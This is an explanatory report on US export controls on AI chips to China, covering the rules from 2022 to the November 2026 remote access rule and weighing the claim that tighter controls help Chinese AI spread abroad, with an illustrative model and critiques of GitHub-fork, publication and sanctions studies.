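# Whether tighter AI chip export controls help China spread its AI abroad

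## What the chip controls restrict and what it means to spread AI abroad

Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to restrict China's access to the advanced computer chips that companies use to build and run artificial intelligence (AI). Export controls are government rules that require a licence, which officials often refuse, before listed goods or technology may go to certain countries or companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the chip rules. BIS says the early rounds aimed to keep China from buying advanced chips and from making the kinds that matter most for military advantage.

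Critics make the backfire argument, that tighter chip controls help China spread its AI abroad. They say each tightening pushes Chinese developers toward cheap, openly released AI models and domestic chips, which then spread through the rest of the world. Defenders answer that a country short of chips cannot supply others, and that delaying Chinese AI is worth the drawbacks in any case. The two sides can easily argue about different things, because the controls now consist of separate measures that bind different buyers, and "AI" can mean a processor, a rented server, a downloadable model or a phone app.

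### Why AI runs on a few kinds of chip

An AI model is, in practice, a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. To produce an answer, a computer turns the user's text into numbers, multiplies them by the weights and adds up the results, many billions of times over. An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H200 or Huawei's Ascend, is a processor designed to do thousands of these calculations at once. It also needs fast memory beside it to supply the numbers, or it sits idle. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* notes that AI hardware needs both processing logic and memory, and that US rules at first restricted only the logic. The processing power available for these calculations is called compute.

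Companies use compute to train AI models and to run them, which is called inference. In training, the developer runs a very large amount of text through the model, measures the errors, adjusts the model's weights slightly and repeats. Training the largest models takes thousands of chips working together for weeks or months, and the speed of the links between them matters a great deal because they must keep exchanging results. In inference, a single answer takes little compute, and one server can often hold the whole model. But the chip has to read the weights again for each new piece of text, so memory speed often limits how fast it can answer. The total compute needed for inference also grows with the number of users. A shortage of chips therefore slows work on a company's next model and also limits how many people can use its current one. Weaker chips are less of a problem for inference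 than for training because the work splits into many small independent jobs.

BIS sets its limits using a measure called total processing performance (TPP). TPP is twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers in use. The rate is doubled because each step counts as two operations. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 times 8, or 15,832. The H200 has the same TPP, though its memory is larger and faster. TPP doesn't account for memory or the links between chips, so BIS has had to add other tests.

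### The rules from 2022 to early 2026

The rule of 7 October 2022 required a licence for sales to China of AI chips above a performance threshold, and it also restricted the machines for making advanced chips. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* dates the American effort to 2018. It says China adopted an industrial policy in 2014 that aimed at a world-leading position in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030. Any claim that the controls caused China's drive for home-made chips has to account for this earlier policy.

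A year later, BIS issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023), BIS dropped a test based on the speed of the links between chips and added one for performance density, so that buyers could not assemble a restricted amount of computing power from many small chips. It extended the licence requirement to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, wherever they took delivery. It also expanded the list of destinations to more than forty, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Officials would presume approval for buyers in most of the newly added countries and denial for China.

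The next round, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), came in early December and extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, and to more chipmaking equipment. BIS also added 140 names to the Entity List, its register of organisations that cannot receive controlled goods without a licence.

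In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world and sorted countries into three tiers. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists the 18 allies and partners that could have bought freely, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Most other countries could have expected approval up to a national cap, and arms-embargoed countries such as China could have expected refusal. Small orders, up to 26,900,000 TPP a year for each customer, would have needed no licence. The rule would also have restricted the weights of the most advanced closed models, but not those of open ones. On 13 May 2025, two days before the main requirements were due to begin,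 BIS announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports.

In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker chip that the company had designed to stay within the 2023 limits.

On 15 January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the policy on sales to China. Officials began to review applications case by case, instead of presuming denial, for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. Those limits cover the H200 and, narrowly, AMD's MI325X, whose TPP is about 20,900, but not Nvidia's B200, at about 36,000. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to customers in the United States, an independent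 American laboratory must test the chips before export, and the seller must certify that the sale will not delay any American order. The change applied only to chips going from the United States to users in China and Macau, so the presumption of denial stayed for a Chinese company's data centre in, say, Malaysia. Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* (2026) describes guidance of 31 May 2026 in which BIS repeated that the worldwide licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies had been in force since 2023 and still applied.

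The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 would extend the Entity List's restrictions to subsidiaries of the companies on it, but it is not in force. BIS (2025) suspended it for a year, until 9 November 2026, as part of a trade truce in which Beijing suspended its own limits on rare-earth exports. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), BIS extended the suspension four days before it was due to lapse and can still bring the rule back.

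### The remote access rule of November 2026

Until late 2026 a Chinese company that could not buy H200s could often rent them through remote access, which means using computing power over the network from a data centre in another country, such as Malaysia or Singapore. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules, since the provider ships nothing to the user. A commentary in the National Law Review (2026) links this gap in the rules to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand suddenly becoming regular top-ten importers of AI chips. According to the commentary, some of those chips probably also reached China illegally.

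On 16 November 2026 BIS released an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which took effect on 19 November. BIS says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries (those other than the United States and China). The rule also formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, eighteen months after BIS announced the repeal.

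The central provision is a worldwide licence requirement for advanced AI chips and servers. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers them needs a licence if they know that the equipment is going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. According to a summary in the National Law Review (2026), a data centre operator that installed its chips lawfully must itself get a licence if it later starts renting that much computing power to a Chinese company, because BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer. Sellers have to find out who their customers' customers are and who owns them. If a data centre will not or cannot tell them, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the restricted use.

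The limit of 12,000,000 TPP is reached with 758 H100s or H200s, at 15,832 TPP each, which fill 95 standard eight-chip servers. It takes only 334 of the newer B200s, or five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. Training a large model takes thousands of chips, and the limit is less than half of what the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer buy each year without a licence. However, the 2025 figure applied to chips delivered to one buyer in a year, while the new limit applies to the computing power that covered companies can use, at one site or across linked sites that work as a pool. A very large data centre therefore stays under the limit if its Chinese customers rent only a small part of it.

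Operators that already rented out more than the limit before the rule appeared have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from its effective date of 19 November, to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

Under a separate provision, exports of advanced AI chips and servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whatever the use, because BIS sees an unacceptable risk that the goods will be diverted. Buyers with headquarters or a parent company in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports each transaction monthly. Officials review licence applications case by case, and the government may add more countries. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the United Arab Emirates has its own requirement, with an exception for approved parties.

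The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, so as written it still allows a Chinese company to rent chips in Virginia. It also exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, the software that ranks products or videos for users. Its legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it power over cloud access, and that Congress has not passed it. BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule already covered any data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power, and it invites companies that read the rule otherwise to report themselves.

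### Denying chips to China and limiting them elsewhere

Some of these measures limit Chinese companies' access to chips, while others make American chips harder to get for buyers in countries such as Brazil, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. Public debate about "tightening" tends to treat the two as the same.

| Measure | Effect on Chinese companies | Effect on buyers in third countries |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Lose the most advanced chips | Little |
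| October 2023 | Lose more chips, and deliveries to their sites abroad | Licences for many more countries, mostly with approval presumed |
| December 2024 | Lose high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools | Little for chip buyers |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Existing denial continues | National caps for most countries, never enforced |
| H20 requirement, April 2025 | Lose a chip made for the Chinese market | None |
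| Case-by-case review, January 2026 | May regain H200-class chips | None |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Lose large-scale rented computing power abroad | Licences for five countries; checks on customers everywhere |

Controls on China and limits on third countries could each backfire and help Chinese AI spread, but in different ways. If denying chips to China backfires, it does so by changing what Chinese producers make: developers economise on compute and give their models away, buyers turn to Huawei, and the resulting products spread abroad. The same shortage, however, leaves Chinese companies with less computing power to offer foreigners. Limits on third countries affect the customer instead. A data-centre owner in Thailand who expects to wait months for an American licence may order Chinese equipment regardless of what Chinese developers are doing, but only if a Chinese supplier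 has equipment to deliver. A person can consistently favour strict denial to China and easy sales to everyone else, and evidence that one policy backfired is not evidence about the other.

In practice, it is hard to deny chips to China without also restricting other countries. Chips and rented computing power reach Chinese companies through third countries, so a government that wants to stop this ends up inspecting Malaysian and Brazilian buyers too. The clearest case is the remote access rule, under which an Indonesian company with no Chinese customers now needs a licence purely because of where it is.

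### The layers at which AI spreads

The AI stack is the layers of technology that a user needs: chips, the software that drives them, cloud services, models and applications. A country can supply just one of these layers. An Indonesian start-up might download a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, run it on Nvidia chips in an American company's data centre, and sell the result under its own name. In that case, China has spread only a model, and American firms earn the money for the hardware and hosting.

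The layers differ most in how many chips a country needs to spread them abroad. Each Ascend processor that China sends to a foreign data centre leaves one fewer for Chinese developers. BIS has also tried to discourage foreign buyers, warning in May 2025 that using certain Ascend chips could breach US export controls.

Cloud services also need a lot of hardware, since the provider must own or rent enough to serve every customer. A Chinese cloud company in Singapore has needed a licence for American AI chips since 2023. Without one, it can now rent only a limited number from other companies nearby, so it has to bring in Chinese chips or stay small.

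With applications, such as a chatbot on a phone, whoever runs the model bears the cost of inference. A Chinese developer with a popular free app abroad uses computing power to answer every question, and if it rents that power in a third country, the rental counts toward the 12,000,000 TPP.

Open-weight models, by contrast, are models whose learned parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. The developer needs chips to train the model once, but each user then supplies the chips for inference. Even a million more users would add almost nothing to the developer's costs or revenue. The remote access rule does not prevent a company in São Paulo from running a Chinese open-weight model for Brazilian customers, although the company may need a licence for the American chips it uses.

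## The argument that tighter controls help China, step by step

Critics often present the backfire argument as one claim, but it contains four, each with its own sequence of causes:

- Chinese developers who are short of chips learn to make cheap models, and poorer buyers prefer cheap models.
- Developers who cannot serve the world from their own data centres publish their weights, and the users supply the compute.
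- Controls keep Nvidia out of China, so Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers grow at home until they can export.
- Countries that cannot get American chips buy Chinese ones.

Any of these could be true while the others are false, and only the claim about refused customers concerns limits on third countries.

### How the claim developed

Critics first warned that controls would speed up Chinese self-reliance, and only later that they would help Chinese AI spread abroad. The October 2022 rules forced American makers of chipmaking machines to pull their engineers out of China's advanced factories, and Washington then pressed Japan and the Netherlands to stop their own companies from servicing machines there. According to *Silent Saboteurs*, an early 2025 analysis by the American research firm Rhodium Group, the Japanese and Dutch companies answered that Chinese engineers who already knew the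 machines would quickly take over the work, and that China would then need foreigners less. By early 2025, Rhodium Group thought US officials had accepted that the policy would speed up Chinese self-reliance and were counting on Chinese companies being unable to compete outside their home market.

Two events in January 2025 turned the debate toward foreign markets. On 13 January the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which set national caps on chips for most countries. On 20 January the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, introduced four months earlier.

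In a statement on the rule, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, warned that countries forced to choose between the United States and China might pick China, because only the United States was threatening to cut them off (ITIF, 2025). In late February, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep in the AI global race* that the rule would give China "a strategic advantage in spreading over time its own AI technology". Critics now state the whole backfire argument in much the same way. But Smith was objecting to caps on countries such as Poland, India and Singapore, and he supported keeping advanced chips away from adversaries.

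Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made this claim about China. In May 2025, a month after the US government required a licence for the H20, he called the controls a failure and said they had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy, and the government support" to advance, as Fortune (2025) reports. A week later he told investors that protecting Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad", according to GamesBeat.

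### Cheap models from scarce chips

*DeepSeek Reflects Both the Success and Failure of US Tech Containment Against China*, published in The Diplomat in February 2025, explains how a chip shortage could lead to wider use of Chinese AI. A developer who cannot buy the best chips has to get more out of weaker ones. The resulting model costs less to train and run, so businesses and governments in poorer countries can afford it. The article suggests that without the controls, Chinese companies might have copied the American approach of spending heavily on hardware.

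The argument works only if the shortage caused the savings, which is not obvious, since any company that pays for chips and electricity has a reason to use less of both. It also requires Chinese models to stay cheaper after competitors learn the same methods.

DeepSeek made that second condition harder to meet by publishing its model weights and details of its training process. Rhodium Group expected developers elsewhere to adopt the new techniques and use the savings to build larger models. The useful work a developer gets is roughly its number of chips multiplied by its efficiency. If an American company has four times as much compute as a Chinese company and both double their efficiency, the American company still gets four times as much useful work. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, told The Cipher Brief that efficiency and raw compute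 are not substitutes for each other in the most advanced models.

But most buyers don't need the most advanced model. James Sanders, of the Center for a New American Security, pointed out in the same article that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls over time, even as the compute needed to lead the field rises. Chinese companies short of chips concentrate on the cheaper, less capable part of the market. So the controls may steer them toward customers American companies neglect, without giving them any technical lead.

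American companies could compete for those customers by cutting prices. In early 2025, DeepSeek charged about 4% of what OpenAI charged for access to o1, according to Rhodium Group, which estimated OpenAI's profit margin on such sales at 50% to 75%. Even at the higher margin, OpenAI could have cut its price by only three quarters before losing money on each sale, and would still have charged about six times as much as DeepSeek. Margins alone therefore don't explain the gap, though it's unclear from these figures how much of the rest came from the controls.

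### Publishing weights instead of serving users

DeepSeek's app reached the top of download charts outside China in late January 2025, and then its growth stalled. Rhodium Group blames limited compute, which left DeepSeek unable to serve so many new users. Over the following weeks, American cloud companies and app makers such as Perplexity began running DeepSeek's weights on their own machines, so people abroad could use the model without DeepSeek's chips.

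A company that publishes its model's weights gives up some of the fees it could have charged for running the model. A chip shortage reduces this loss, because a company with too few chips to serve those customers could not have collected the fees anyway. Publishing also lets the company benefit from other people's work on the model. Rhodium Group argues that sharing research openly offsets part of the disadvantage Chinese developers face from running fewer experiments.

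The controls help China in this way only if its developers would otherwise have kept their weights private. Meta has plenty of American chips and still published the weights of its Llama models, partly, according to Rhodium Group, to undercut rivals that sell access to closed models. Chinese developers also have to be free to keep publishing. In mid-2026 The American Conservative's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* cited reports that the Chinese government was considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Under such limits, foreigners would keep the weights they already had but might not get the weights of newer models.

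A deeper problem is that a developer with fewer chips trains fewer models and finishes them later. Models go out of date, and users can switch when a better one appears. So a chip shortage makes a developer more willing to give models away, but it also leaves the developer with fewer up-to-date models to release. Developers can partly make up the difference through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, but someone else has to build the stronger model first.

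Huang thinks the United States also gains when people use open models such as DeepSeek's and Alibaba's, as long as the models run on American chips, according to Nikkei Asia's *US wins if DeepSeek runs on American AI chips, Nvidia CEO says*.

### A home market without Nvidia

*The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (Castro, 2026) gives the fullest account of how controls could help Chinese chipmakers. Daniel Castro, president of ITIF, writes that five years earlier Nvidia dominated the Chinese market and Chinese developers wrote their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Once American supply became uncertain, Chinese companies turned to suppliers that Washington could not cut off. Huawei gained customers, which helped it expand its research and production. Chinese companies that had preferred American chips began designing products for Chinese chips and developing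 the software and networking equipment to go with them. Castro accepts that the controls have delayed Chinese projects and forced companies to use worse technology, but he expects them to create a stronger competitor in the long run.

Chinese chipmakers gain partly at the expense of Chinese companies that build models. In an interview for *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026), Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, says Chinese chipmakers now have the whole domestic market, while higher costs will slow innovation at the AI firms.

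For tighter controls to help China abroad, its chipmakers must also make more chips than domestic buyers want, or the government must send chips overseas while those buyers wait. Paul Triolo, a technology policy expert at the consultancy Albright Stonebridge, told Pak that Chinese chipmakers have not kept up with demand, though he thinks this could change from 2027. While the shortage lasts, keeping Nvidia out helps Huawei less than it seems to. When a competitor leaves, a company that already sells every chip it can make gets higher prices and a longer waiting list, but it does not immediately get more factories. The extra profit can pay for new factories later if the company can buy or build the machines for them.

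In *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (May 2025), the think tank ITIF opposed limits on chips but supported limits on the machines that make them, because "it's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". But if the limits on machines work, Huawei can't make enough chips to export many, and limits on chips won't create the foreign competition that ITIF fears. ITIF's argument against limits on chips therefore depends on China getting around the limits on machines, and ITIF allows that China may find ways around some of the barriers over time.

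Castro's evidence of Chinese influence abroad is that, since R1 came out, new Chinese models have been downloaded more than those of any other country. But foreigners can run many of these models on Nvidia's chips, so the downloads are weak evidence of whether anyone abroad will buy Huawei's.

Defenders also object that Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before the controls. ITIF lists national investment funds of 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, all following China's 2014 industrial policy. The first fund came eight years before the October 2022 rules, although the largest came after them. David Feith, a former National Security Council official now at the Hudson Institute, told a Senate committee in June 2026 that China had come to lead in solar panels, batteries, high-speed rail and other industries without comparable American controls. Feith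 (2026) concludes in *AI and the American Dream* that selling China more chips would subsidise its drive for self-reliance. The comparison with other industries shows that controls aren't necessary for Chinese industrial success, but they could still have made Chinese chipmakers move faster, and only that extra speed counts as backfire.

If American supply keeps Chinese buyers loyal, loosening the rules should bring them back. Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, from February 2026, found that allowing H200 sales did not appear to be changing China's push for its own AI stack. Castro himself says that Chinese agencies and industry associations have opposed a return to American suppliers after Washington eased its rules. Defenders of the controls can argue from this that Beijing would have pursued self-sufficiency anyway. Critics can reply that the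 controls changed minds in Beijing for good, as Huang did when he said "this mistake is hard to unwind" in an interview reported in Business Today's *Nvidia's China dilemma*. But if Huang is right, lifting the controls now would not bring the Chinese market back, so the backfire argument is a better reason to regret the original controls than to lift them.

Some critics add that American chipmakers lose revenue that would have paid for research, and Asia Society says the restrictions may have this effect. In the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026, customers headquartered in China provided $7.9 billion, or about 8%, of Nvidia's revenue, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). Losing the remaining sales would hurt Nvidia, but it no longer depends on China to fund its next chip.

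### Countries that cannot get American chips

Microsoft complained mainly that the AI Diffusion Rule would weaken customers' confidence in their future supply of American chips. Governments and companies that build data centres plan several years ahead and want to know that they can buy more chips later. If they suspect that Washington will limit the supply, they may look for another seller even before it blocks a sale. Smith said that Beijing was already telling governments that they could not rely on the United States (Semafor, *Microsoft calls US chip curbs a ‘strategic misstep’ in global AI race*, 2025). Once a customer has trained its staff and written its software for Chinese chips, a later change in the American rules may not win it back.

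Smith compared the danger to the rise of Chinese companies in 5G mobile networks, where Chinese manufacturers had equipment ready to sell around the world. In early 2025 Rhodium Group found that Huawei had been building data centres abroad, especially in the Middle East and North Africa, but that none of these centres had the hardware to run AI. A country that can't get American or Chinese chips may wait or rent computing power from an American cloud company.

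Rhodium Group infers that the Diffusion Rule was meant to tie other countries to American infrastructure before China could make enough chips to offer an alternative. American cloud companies that wanted approval under the rule had to submit plans for limiting Chinese equipment in their data centres. This reasoning holds only while China has little to sell. Beijing has been working toward self-sufficiency for more than a decade, so Chinese suppliers will probably reach these markets eventually whatever Washington does, and countries that resent American caps may be more willing to buy from them.

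Feith wants tight limits on Chinese buyers and easier sales to friendly countries. He says the Trump administration had some good reasons to stop enforcing the Diffusion Rule, and he supports a bill that would speed up exports to allies and partners.

### What happens when a country loses a quarter of its compute

The parts of the backfire argument are in tension. A chip shortage leads Chinese developers to economise and publish their weights, but Chinese companies need enough chips to export them or build data centres abroad. China could have a shortage now and a surplus later, but it can't spread its AI in both ways at full strength at the same time.

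To see how a shortage affects each layer, suppose a country has 100 units of compute (all numbers here are invented). It uses 40 to train its next model, 40 to serve users at home and 15 to run chatbots and cloud services for foreigners, and it exports the other 5 as chips. It has also published the weights of its current model, which foreigners run on 60 units of their own. Tighter controls then take away 25 of the country's 100 units, and the government decides to protect users at home.

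| Use of compute (invented numbers) | Before | After the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Training the next model | 40 | 30 |
| Users at home | 40 | 40 |
| Hosted services for foreigners | 15 | 5 |
| Chips shipped abroad | 5 | 0 |
| Total the country controls | 100 | 75 |
| Foreigners' own machines running its published weights | 60 | 60 at first |

Hosted services abroad shrink by two thirds and chip exports stop. Foreign use of the published weights does not fall, because the country never supplied the compute to run them. If the foreign customers who lost their hosted service now run the weights themselves, that use rises from 60 to 70 units, and total foreign use of the model, adding hosted services to published weights, stays at 75. Someone who counted only downloads would conclude that the controls had backfired, while someone who counted cloud sales or chips would conclude that they had worked.

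The effect on the next model comes later. If training it takes 480 unit-months of compute, the country needs 12 months with 40 units and 16 months with 30. For the extra four months, foreign users have to choose between an ageing model and newer ones from other countries. If they move 5 units' worth of use to the newer models each month, the country loses 20 units of foreign use, leaving 55. The government could instead keep foreign services and chip exports at 20 units, but if it still protected users at home, only 15 units would be left for training and the next model would take 32 months.

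Losing chips increases the country's influence abroad only if it changes what developers do. Suppose developers would have kept their model weights private if they had owned enough chips to serve foreign users themselves. Foreign use would then have been 15 units without the controls and at least 65 with them. This is the best case for the argument that the controls backfire, and it depends entirely on that assumption.

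Efficiency could also make up for the loss. Developers with 75 units can do the work of 100 if they get a third more out of each one. But if a foreign rival with 400 units learns the same methods, it can do the work of about 533. The rival had four times as much compute before the controls and now has more than five times as much. The country can serve as many people as before at a lower cost, but its best model falls further behind the rival's.

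### Who makes the argument and what they stand to gain

Companies that oppose tighter controls tend to stress the part of the argument that affects their own sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, talks mainly about Chinese chipmakers taking Nvidia's place. When the H20 rule came in, Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory and expected to lose $8 billion in sales, according to The Stack. Fortune reported that its share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% since President Biden took office. Huang resigned in November 2026 over personal relationships that raised security questions, but The Straits Times' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* reports that the board reinstated him eleven days later. Nvidia's best-known advocate therefore still runs the company.

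Microsoft rents out computing power and objected to caps on the data centres it could build abroad. It planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, somewhat less than half of it outside the United States. ITIF does not sell chips, but its supporters include corporations as well as charitable foundations and individuals, according to the note under Castro's essay. Rhodium Group sells research, and in its analysis it questions the assumptions behind the controls without calling for their repeal.

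Defenders of the controls have interests too. Rhodium Group says that OpenAI and its American competitor Anthropic lobbied for wider controls on national security grounds, but also had an obvious business reason to want fewer cheap Chinese rivals. Other supporters work at think tanks and advocacy groups. In *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate*, Carson, McGuire and Steinhauser (2026) urged senators to close the gap that let Chinese companies rent American chips. Brad Carson signed for Americans for Responsible Innovation, and Chris McGuire for the Council on Foreign Relations.

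Feith agrees that the United States should want its AI stack to lead the world, but he thinks selling more chips to China would make this less likely. Chinese companies, he argues, would use the chips to train better models, build stronger cloud services and export AI infrastructure to third countries. In the invented example, Feith would keep the country from getting the 25 units, while Huang would sell them in the hope that its developers stay with American hardware.

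## Whether the controls pushed Chinese developers toward cheap, open models

Researchers cannot observe what Chinese developers would have done since 2022 without the controls, which makes the controls' effect hard to test. They instead compare behaviour just before and just after Washington announced new rules, or compare companies that lost access to American goods with similar companies that did not.

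### Forks on GitHub around American announcements

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to connect American rules with the openness of Chinese AI. It combines Chinese policy documents, a database of open-weight releases, scientific papers, US patents and activity records from GitHub, the website where programmers share code.

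Jin and colleagues mainly measured forks, which are copies that programmers make of someone else's project (a repository) to use or change it. They counted weekly forks in the five weeks around each of four American announcements, using the week before each as the baseline. The announcements were the CHIPS and Science Act of 9 August 2022, which subsidised American chipmaking, and the chip rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. For repositories related to large language models, the technology behind chatbots, forks rose by 0.143 per repository per week in the "China-associated" series and by 0.012 in the American one. That is one extra weekly fork for every seven "China-associated" repositories and every 83 American ones. The researchers also compared these changes with those in other kinds of repository, to exclude any general rise in Chinese programming. They say the gap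 was widest around the rules that cut access to chips.

In their supplement, Jin and colleagues say they classed forks as "China-associated" by the hour of the day, not by anything about the programmers or repositories. Forks up to and including hour 17 went into the Chinese series and later ones into the American series. Jin and colleagues don't give the time zone. If it is Coordinated Universal Time, which GitHub's public records use, the Chinese hours run from 8 a.m. to 2 a.m. in Beijing. Those hours cover the Chinese working day, but also the whole working day in Europe and India and the morning in New York, so a programmer in Berlin would almost always count as Chinese.

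The uneven split matters because the results are measured in forks, not percentages. Suppose a repository gets three forks a week in the Chinese hours and one in the American hours, and interest in AI then grows by 5% everywhere. Forks rise by 0.15 in the Chinese series and 0.05 in the American one, so Chinese programmers seem to have reacted three times as strongly even though everyone reacted equally. The reported gap is about twelve to one, so the uneven split probably doesn't explain all of it, but nobody can tell how much it does explain without sorting the forks by where people live.

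Holidays complicate the comparison too. The week before the October 2022 rule was China's National Day holiday, so Chinese activity would have risen afterwards regardless. Thanksgiving fell in the week before the December 2024 rule, which would have lowered the American starting point. Comparing with other repositories should remove much of this effect, but it can't remove the effect of AI news from the same weeks. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a popular open image generator, thirteen days after the CHIPS Act, and Jin and colleagues picked their AI repositories from a list that covers generative AI in general. If their window means five weeks on each side, it also includes DeepSeek's release of V3 on 26 December 2024. They describe their results as associations, and the design can't support a stronger claim.

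Even a clean result would be about forking projects, which is different from publishing models. A programmer in Shanghai who copies the code for Meta's Llama adds to the Chinese total. So the forks suggest that programmers turned to open AI software when American supply looked uncertain, but they don't show why Alibaba or DeepSeek released its weights. Jin and colleagues do show that Chinese open-weight releases grew quickly after 2022. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in November of that year, and companies in many countries then began building language models.

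### Research on efficiency, and who uses the models

If a shortage of chips pushed Chinese researchers to use less compute, they should have published more about how to do so. Jin and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of AI preprints from 2022 to the end of 2025 for terms such as "quantization", "GPU-hours" and "edge device", and sorted the matches into six topics. After the third quarter of 2022, China gained on the United States in work on compressing models, running them faster, adapting them with less compute and fitting them onto small devices. Jin and colleagues conclude that Chinese research shifted its emphasis toward saving compute.

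Jin and colleagues' measure can't quite support that conclusion. It is the difference between the Chinese and American counts, and China's output of AI papers was growing faster than America's in general, as they also show. Suppose each country publishes 1,000 papers, of which 100 are about efficiency. Later China publishes 2,000, with 200 on efficiency, and the United States publishes 1,200, with 120 on efficiency. China's lead in efficiency papers has grown from zero to 80, yet a tenth of each country's papers are still about efficiency. Jin and colleagues also count each author of a paper separately, so larger Chinese teams would raise the figure as well. Comparing the share of each country's research devoted to efficiency would settle the matter.

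Jin and colleagues found wide use of Chinese models among researchers. In preprints, American and Chinese scientists mention Alibaba's Qwen models and DeepSeek's at broadly similar rates. They also found only a modest preference for home-country models among 46 groups of companies whose staff publish AI research, 35 of them American and 11 Chinese. On GitHub, forks of the leading open models grew at similar rates in both series just after release, then levelled off earlier in the American one, although this comparison relies on the same clock.

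US patents are the exception. They often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues suspect that American companies use Chinese models but avoid naming them in legal documents. Publication delays may also explain part of the gap, since the US patent office generally publishes applications 18 months after filing. An application filed in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, would not normally have appeared until July 2026.

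This evidence is about Americans and Chinese. Jin and colleagues put scientists from every other country into a single group, so their figures provide little information about Indonesia or Brazil, where the United States and China compete for users.

### Evidence from older export controls

Economists have stronger evidence about an earlier rule. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, studied a 2007 US rule that restricted sales to China of civilian goods with military uses. BIS first proposed to cover 77 product categories, then removed 18 at the last stage after a review. The study compares Chinese companies that had been importing goods that stayed on the list with companies that had been importing the removed goods, since BIS nearly restricted their supplies too. The estimated effect of the rule is the change among the first group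 minus the change among the second.

| Outcome after the 2007 rule | Estimated effect found by Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Imports of controlled goods from the United States | down 89.5% |
| Imports of controlled goods from all countries | down 55.4% |
| Research spending | up 49.1% |
| Patent applications | up 41.3% |
| Active inventors | up 30.4% |
| Chinese suppliers' patent applications related to the controlled goods | up 361% |

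The affected companies' patents also increased in fields unrelated to the goods they could no longer buy, while their Chinese suppliers concentrated on those goods. The effects appeared quickly and grew over time, mostly among companies that the state did not own. This is good evidence that Chinese companies respond to American controls with more research, which is one step in the argument that the controls backfire.

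A company that has to reinvent a part it used to buy will spend more on research and file more patents but may still end up with a worse part, so those increases are limited evidence that the research was useful. Total imports of the controlled goods fell by more than half, so other foreign sellers did not fill the gap. BIS also chose which goods to control mainly by their military usefulness, so rising Chinese military demand may have encouraged research at the affected companies over the same years. The 2007 rule did not restrict the machines a Chinese supplier would need to catch up as thoroughly as the rules since 2022 restrict chipmaking tools.

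A Chinese study of later sanctions found effects of similar size. Stephen Chen reported in the South China Morning Post that Liu Lanjian of Chang'an University and colleagues had examined nearly 1,000 high-tech companies between 2010 and 2020. Research spending in the sanctioned industries rose by 52.9% and patent applications by 57.6%, but the cost of innovation also rose. Neither group looked at whether companies gave their results away, so their work addresses only the claim about effort, not the one about openness.

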